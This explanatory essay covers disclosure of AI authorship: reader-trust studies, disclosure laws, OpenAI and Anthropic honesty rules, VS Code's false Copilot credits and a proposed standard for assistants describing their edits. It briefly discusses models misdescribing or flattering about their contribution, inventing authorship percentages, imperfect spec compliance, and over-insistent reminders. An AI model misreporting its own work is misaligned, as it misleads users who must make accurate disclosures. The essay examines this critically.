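A label could state how much of the text came from AI. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025) tested how 261 people in Japan responded to this information. Each participant read four texts, drawn from a set ranging from apology letters to encyclopedia entries, and rated the author. They were then told that AI had "generated or edited" a certain percentage of the text, between 0% and 100%, saw the sentences attributed to AI highlighted, and rated the author again. The researchers had invented the percentages, and a model had written all the texts.

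Across 990 evaluations, readers rated the author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable when the percentage of AI involvement was higher. Ratings of competence fell a little more than half as steeply as ratings of trustworthiness. Personal messages, such as a letter to a friend in hospital, lost the most trust and goodwill. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

The participants' comments suggest that they paid attention to the stated AI share. Of 183 comments that described AI as an appropriate aid, 125 concerned texts with a stated share below 50%. Of 103 that complained of too little human effort, 77 concerned texts with a share of 50% or more. But even a small share could matter. One reader doubted the sincerity of an apology letter because AI had supposedly contributed 10%.

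The phrase "generated or edited" could make such a percentage misleading for real mixed work. If a model had lightly edited every sentence of an article the residents wrote themselves, the label would show 100%, just as it would for an article that a model wrote from a one-line prompt.

Another option is to describe in words what the model did. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, compared short and long descriptions in a laboratory study. ChatGPT had either lightly adapted the news articles or generated most of their text. One short notice read "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The long notices also listed the tasks AI had performed, confirmed that humans had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. The researchers recruited 40 people but excluded six who had missed a notice. The remaining 34 responded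 as follows:

| Disclosure | Trust in the article (3 to 15) | Articles whose source readers checked | Readers who would subscribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.26 | 31% | 50% |
| One line | 10.43 | 42% | 44% |
| Detailed | 9.94 | 46% | 28% |

The long notices lowered trust significantly only for lifestyle articles. Only four of 18 readers (22%) would subscribe after long notices about heavy AI use, significantly fewer than with no disclosure, but the sample was small. Everyone read the unlabelled articles first, so the order could explain some of the differences. For the lightly adapted articles, the long notice mentioned help with structure and fact-checking, while the short one mentioned only an extra layer of editing. Readers may have reacted to the greater AI use the long notice described, not to its length.

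Even so, 22 of the 34 preferred the detailed version. Fifteen suggested a short notice that readers could open for more information, much like the optional second layer in the EU's code of practice. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) lists other ideas from readers, including a display of the AI share, a general statement by the news outlet and a "no AI" label. Prajod also warns that a one-line notice that mentions AI without explaining its use can lead readers to look for signs of it.

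Readers may care less about the division of labour than about whether the text is right. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed 81 people short academic summaries and asked them to rate the truth of the claims from 0 to 10. Without a notice, false summaries scored 6.28 and true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. With a "Made with AI" banner, false summaries scored 5.04 and true ones 6.70. With a panel showing how many claims had sources, the scores were 3.93 and 8.08.

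True summaries scored higher with the banner than without it, although Zhang and colleagues argue that the banner unfairly penalises accurate text. The panel's advantage is an upper limit, because the researchers made sure that the panel was always correct. In their tests, the automatic scoring system meant to supply such a panel was barely better than chance at identifying false answers. A human fact-checker could supply the same kind of information. For version 3, the residents could write that a model drafted the article from their notes and that a named member checked each figure against the engineers' report.

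### What readers make of unlabelled work

Labels could also change how people judge unlabelled work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) explains that, in research on fact-checking, when only some items carry a warning, the others gain credibility. Altay and Gilardi looked for this effect with AI labels and did not find it in either experiment. The result may differ for pictures. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which AI labels made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images.

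Readers do not always assume that a person wrote unlabelled text. In a study by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of participants who saw no label thought a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure.

This uncertainty can hurt people who used no AI. The paper on face evaluation also describes an experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles, which most websites now contain.

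Readers do not automatically penalise unlabelled AI help. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found no general penalty for posts that a model had refined. Instructing the model to add new material could even make a post seem more credible, although nobody had verified the additions.

### Why careful users may stay silent

These findings give writers a reason to hide AI use. Suppose that disclosure would certainly lower trust in a reporter by 16 points, and exposure would lower it by 40. If trust were the only concern, the reporter would do better to stay silent whenever the chance of exposure was below 40%. Many reporters would probably estimate a lower chance than that for lightly edited text. Schilke and Reimann warn that the penalty can encourage concealment and punish those who comply, even when their work is just as good.

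Disclosure can lead readers to trust the less reliable of two articles. A reporter who checks every fact in a model's draft and discloses the model's help may lose trust, while a colleague who publishes an unchecked draft without a label loses none unless somebody finds out.

Some disclosure rules create this problem more than others. The EU's review exemption lets careful publishers avoid it lawfully, and Amazon does not require authors to tell readers that they used AI. New York's bill would not exempt a model-written story, however well an editor had checked it.

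In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that strictly enforcing a compulsory disclosure policy, for example with AI detectors, can persuade people to comply because they risk exposure if they don't. However, detectors often flag human writing that a model has only polished, so they could expose people whose AI use the policy didn't require them to declare.

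### The case for disclosing anyway

Disclosure may be justified even when it lowers readers' trust. Russell and colleagues cite Pew Research Center surveys in which 76% of Americans considered it highly important to know whether AI had produced a text, and 56% said they would have less confidence in a news article if AI had written it. If readers trust a columnist partly because they think the columnist wrote every word, a columnist who doesn't disclose AI help keeps that trust by leaving them misinformed. The loss of trust is unfair mainly when a vague label makes readers overestimate how much the model contributed, and a clearer description can correct that.

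Disclosing AI use is also in writers' own interest. A regular columnist or a local association needs readers' trust for years, and each article with undisclosed AI use is another chance of exposure. Schilke and Reimann conclude that being upfront may be the better policy for this reason. Disclosure can also improve readers' opinion of a publisher. Half of the 34 readers in the study by Prajod and colleagues said they would think well of a news outlet that disclosed its AI use, although fewer were willing to subscribe to one.

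The penalty for disclosing AI use may shrink as more people disclose, and those who disclose later may largely avoid it. Part of the penalty arises because AI use seems unusual, and it will keep seeming unusual while most users hide it. Schilke and Reimann think workplaces could reduce the penalty by treating AI use as normal and legitimate, but they do not yet know whether the penalty will fade.

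## What an assistant should tell users about its own contribution

Writers can describe a model's part in their work accurately only if they know what it did. Someone who asks for a light tidy-up may get back an article with a new structure and a changed claim, and then tell readers in good faith that AI only corrected the grammar. The assistant (the chatbot or writing tool through which a person uses a model) received the original and produced the revision, so it can often describe the changes more fully than the writer can.

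### Who has to disclose what

Three questions about an assistant's honesty are easy to confuse:

- Does the assistant disclose that it is an AI system?
- Does it accurately describe what it did to a text?
- Does it mention that the user may have to disclose the use of AI?

Companies have the legal duty to disclose that a chatbot is artificial. This duty falls on the provider in the EU and usually on the business that runs the chatbot in US states. Some states have also passed laws against chatbots claiming to be human.

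The duty to disclose AI use in a finished work mostly falls on whoever publishes or submits it, such as the deployer in the EU, the person who posts on a Chinese platform or the author who submits a paper to a journal.

No disclosure law in the EU, China, India, South Korea or the US states seems to require an assistant to tell its user what it changed, and the hidden marks that providers add don't show this either. But users often need this information to meet their own duties. For version 2 of the residents' article, a journal would want to know whether the model had only smoothed the sentences or had reorganised the argument.

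South Korea and China require some providers to give their users general notices, but those notices would not help the residents' group work out whether its article needs a label.

### Honesty rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 edition, an assistant should not pretend to be human. By default, it should not mislead users or third parties by stating falsehoods or deliberately leaving out anything that would materially change the user's understanding. It should also be open about its actions, especially any that a reasonable user might find surprising or important.

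If a resident asks for grammar corrections and the model also moves two paragraphs, it should mention the move, because the resident wouldn't expect it. OpenAI rules out white lies too, so a model that has rewritten half an article should not flatter the writer by claiming it barely changed a word.

One of OpenAI's examples comes close to describing mixed work. A user asks for type annotations in a short piece of code. In the approved chat reply, the assistant adds them, mentions the one small change it made to a number, and points out a possible bug it didn't fix. If a program will use the output directly, the approved reply is only the code.

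Users and developers (the companies that build products on OpenAI's models) can override the honesty rule, but only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that an assistant should not drift from such a rule because of the mood of a conversation, and that an explicit instruction keeps the change visible.

In another example, a company has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and wants to keep the model secret. When a user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4, OpenAI approves of Fred answering that it isn't sure and is just a bot named Fred. The user learns that Fred is a bot but not which model wrote the text. This could cause trouble for a programmer contributing to the Linux kernel project, which wants contributors to name the model version, because the programmer could truthfully name only Fred.

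Read literally, the October edition would also let a developer instruct an assistant to claim to be human. OpenAI separately requires its models to follow the law, which would prevent this where such claims are illegal. It also warns that using a model's output to mislead others may violate its usage policies.

Anthropic has a firmer rule. Its constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, forbids Claude to deny being an AI to a user who "sincerely wants to know", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. The rule applies even when Claude is playing an AI character with another name. Because of the word "sincerely", Claude can still play a ship's captain who says he is human in a story the user asked for. A user who writes another character's question to the captain is not trying to find out what Claude is.

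In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz discusses what Anthropic calls "performative assertions". Statements made while playing devil's advocate or a character are not sincere claims, so they do not count as lies. The same seems to apply to a draft in the user's voice. A resident who asks for an article that begins "I went to Tuesday's council meeting" will not think the model is claiming to have been there.

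OpenAI treats ghostwriting as ordinary work in its examples. Two approved replies, an email to colleagues in the user's voice and a bakery's post about a Mother's Day discount, include no AI notice. When a user asks for a Valentine's card for a husband, OpenAI objects to a generic card but not to a machine writing one.

This is reasonable for the user, who knows where the draft came from, but readers don't know. People have long accepted that politicians employ speechwriters, and a signature on a letter usually means that the sender stands behind it, not that the sender chose every word. But in Nakano and colleagues' experiment in Japan, personal messages lost the most trust when readers learned of AI involvement, so some recipients seem to expect the sender to have done more than sign. A text ghostwritten by AI is plainly dishonest if it says that no AI was involved.

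Models do not always follow these documents. In its own tests, OpenAI measured overall compliance with the Model Spec at 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. The tests cover the whole document, so they do not measure how often a model misdescribes its edits. OpenAI has also changed the rules since October 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, a revision in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

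### How coding assistants credit themselves

In software projects, the natural place to credit an assistant is the commit, the record programmers make of each change. A commit names an author and includes a short message.

GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, offers a Copilot agent that works on programming tasks in the background. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that each of the agent's commits lists Copilot as the author and the person who set the task as the co-author. The commit message now also links to a log of the session, so reviewers can see why the agent made a change. These details give reviewers much more information than an "AI" label would. A contributor to the Linux kernel would still have to follow that project's own rules on tags and sign-off.

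By contrast, Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, keeps the person as author and can add a line naming Copilot as co-author. Users can choose no credit, credit for code from a chat or an agent, or credit for any AI-generated code, according to dmitrivMS in *VS Code changes default for Copilot co-author attribution in commit messages*. The broadest option might credit Copilot for completing a routine phrase, which the Linux project does not expect contributors to declare.

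The credit was off by default when Microsoft introduced it in March 2026. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that Microsoft's developers switched the default to the widest option on 16 April. The change reached users about a week later. heise online's *WTF* describes frustration and confusion among programmers, although they could turn the credit off.

The bigger problem was that VS Code also credited Copilot for commits that people had written entirely without it, even when they had disabled the AI features. Microsoft reversed the change after developers noticed, according to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft!*

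A true credit that a tool adds without asking is annoying, but it may help someone who would otherwise forget a disclosure their project requires. A false credit can harm the programmer. Gentoo and QEMU refuse AI-written code, so it could get a human-written contribution rejected, and an employer who forbids AI tools might not believe the programmer's denial. False credits also make true ones less useful, because reviewers can no longer tell which commits deserve a closer look.

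If the credit is off by default, readers would learn little from its absence about who wrote the code, because many people never change a default setting.

VS Code's credit to Copilot went wrong because it did not depend on what Copilot had done. A writing assistant could make the same mistake if it added "written with AI" to every text it handled. The writer should also be able to see and correct the description of the assistant's contribution before anyone else reads it.

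### What information an assistant has

Within one conversation, an assistant has both the text the user pasted and the text it returned, so it can list the changes it made. Ordinary software can check that list word by word.

Even this record can be incomplete. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may cut parts of a very long conversation, and that the user may not know which parts the model still has. A novelist who had worked with it for weeks might get a description of its contribution based mainly on the latest chapters. Developers can also insert messages that look like the assistant's but that it didn't generate. The assistant might then say it wrote a paragraph that a person had written.

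An assistant normally has no information about work done elsewhere. In version 3 it drafts the article, but the person may check the facts by telephone and rewrite the draft in a word processor. The person's notes might also have come from another company's chatbot. A careful reply would therefore refer to "the text you gave me" rather than "your own writing".

OpenAI also points out that an assistant rarely knows how people will use its output. The assistant cannot consider a sign-off, as in version 5, unless the user mentions it.

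An assistant cannot reliably tell whether it wrote a text that it has no record of. If an editor pastes in a reporter's article and asks, "Did you write this?", the assistant can judge only by style, as an AI detector does, and can make the same mistakes. This is harder than detecting AI writing in general, because the assistant must also distinguish one model's prose from that of all the others.

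A confident "yes" could get the reporter fired. The assistant should say that it can't tell and suggest better evidence, such as the reporter's drafts or the provider's detection tool, though failing to find a mark would prove little.

### Should an assistant volunteer a reminder?

The duty to disclose often falls on people who have never heard of it. Few members of a residents' group will have read Article 50(4), and a first-time author may not know that Amazon asks about AI. One sentence from the assistant at the right moment could help them avoid a rejected book or a complaint to a regulator. It could also protect their reputation, since people tend to trust someone less when their use of AI is exposed than when they admit it.

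OpenAI's rules support such reminders in principle. Under these rules, an assistant should briefly point out when a request may conflict with the user's longer-term goals, and then respect the user's decision. In OpenAI's example, a user who plans to quit a job the next day asks for a resignation letter, and the approved reply first mentions that the user had wanted a stable income while saving for a home. Telling an author that a journal requires a declaration is much less intrusive.

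Much of what people write with an assistant is private, and a reminder under every birthday message would be tiresome. OpenAI discourages needless disclaimers and reminders that the assistant is an AI, partly because users may find them condescending. People also stop reading warnings they see too often. OpenAI similarly says that agents that ask permission for trivial steps can teach users to approve everything automatically.

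Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 requests concern work that someone must label or declare. If the assistant adds a reminder to every reply, 970 of the 1,000 reminders are irrelevant. If it adds one only when the user mentions a use that a rule might cover, it might give 30 reminders, 20 of them relevant. It would miss ten people who needed a reminder, but the other 20 would be far more likely to read theirs.

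A reminder can also be wrong about the law. The European Commission reversed its draft position on translations, so a model trained on the draft guidelines could give outdated advice. In New York, the right answer may change by the end of December, the governor's deadline for deciding on the FAIR News Act. A reminder that ignored the EU's review exemption could lead the group in version 3 to add a label it doesn't need, which might make some readers trust the group less.

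These objections seem strong enough to rule out automatic reminders, but not reminders that respond to what the user has said. The assistant should mention the rule once, as something to check, and carry on with the work if the user doesn't respond. OpenAI forbids its models from pursuing goals of their own as enforcers of law or morality, and an assistant that kept bringing up labels would come close to doing that.

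### A proposed standard

A workable standard for assistants might have four parts. This is a proposal, not a summary of any law or company policy:

1. Describe the work by action: the assistant corrected, rewrote or drafted text, or supplied facts.
2. Give no invented percentage.
3. Mention a disclosure rule when the use that the user has stated makes one likely.
4. Do not help with a false declaration of sole authorship.

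The four verbs correspond fairly well to what users need to know:

| Action | What the assistant did | Why it matters to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Fixed spelling, grammar or layout | Amazon, Springer Nature and Elsevier ask for no declaration |
| Rewrote | Changed the style, order or structure of the user's text | A journal may want a declaration, and someone should check that the meaning survived |
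| Drafted | Produced new text from notes or a request | Amazon requires a declaration, and an EU publisher may need a review or a label |
| Supplied facts | Added information that the user had not provided | A reviewer should check these facts first |

One job can involve several of these actions. The assistant doesn't need to list them after every small edit, but it should if the user asks, plans to publish the text or gets more changes than they requested. For a long text, it could summarise the main changes and offer a full list, which is how OpenAI wants its models to report extensive side effects of their actions.

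A verb such as "drafted" or "edited" usually gives the user more information than a percentage, even though the percentage sounds more exact. The percentage depends on whether someone counts retained words, edits or changes of meaning, and a model that has not counted anything may make one up. If the user pastes in the final version of an article, the assistant can report a real count, for example that 400 of the draft's 600 words remain. It should not turn this into a claim that the article is "67% AI", because the count does not show who supplied the facts or the argument.

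The ban on false declarations goes further than OpenAI's October 2025 rules, which let an explicit instruction override the default against misleading third parties. OpenAI's rule against helping with illegal conduct would still prevent some of these declarations. In one example, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, and the approved response is to decline and offer help with an appeal. An assistant could likewise decline to write "no AI was used" and offer an accurate sentence instead.

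This refusal should be narrow. It should not cover writing in the user's voice or leaving out a notice that no rule requires, since neither is a false declaration. A novelist may need a character who lies about having written a book. A user may also have written a book alone and want help wording a statement that says so, and the assistant should help unless the conversation shows that the statement is false.

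A determined user can get around the refusal by typing the sentence themselves or starting a new conversation, so the rule would prevent few lies. But the assistant would at least not write a statement that its own record contradicts.

Automated work needs a different arrangement. Suppose a newspaper's software sends approved stories to a model to be shortened and publishes the results directly. Nobody would read the assistant's description of its contribution, and if the description were included in the output, it could end up in the published story. The newspaper would have to store the description separately, much as GitHub links Copilot's commits to a log.

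### Replies for versions 1, 3 and 5

Suppose that a member of the residents' group tells the assistant that the article will appear on the group's public website in an EU country. In version 1, the member pastes in a finished article and asks for grammar corrections. The assistant could reply:

> I corrected the spelling and grammar in the text you gave me. I didn't change the structure, the tone or any facts.

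This reply mentions no disclosure rule, because corrected grammar is unlikely to require a label. In version 3, the member supplies notes and asks for a 600-word article:

> I drafted this from your notes. The year the reservoir opened wasn't in them, so I'd check that first. Since you plan to publish this in the EU, it may need an AI label unless someone who knows the subject reviews the content and your group takes editorial responsibility.

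The member later returns with the edited article and asks how to describe the model's part. The assistant still has its draft, so it can compare the two texts:

> About 400 of the 600 words in my draft remain. I can't tell who made the changes or checked the facts. If this is accurate, you could write: "An AI model drafted this article from our notes. One of our members rewrote part of it and checked the facts."

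The group could lawfully publish version 3 without that note. If it wants to be open anyway, Altay and Gilardi's experiments suggest that the note's wording would probably do less harm than a bare "AI-generated" label.

In version 5, the member mentions that the group approved the article yesterday and asks for a livelier version:

> I rewrote the introduction and reordered the sections, so this is no longer the text your group approved. I suggest having someone review it again before you publish it, starting with the sentence about water charges, which I shortened. Without a new review, it will probably need an AI label in the EU.

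If the member had not mentioned the approval, the assistant could have described the rewrite but not warned that the group might lose its exemption. If the member then asked for a footer stating that residents had written every word, the assistant should decline and suggest something true:

> I can't write that, because I drafted the article and have just rewritten it. You could say: "We researched and edited this article. An AI model wrote the first draft and the final revision."
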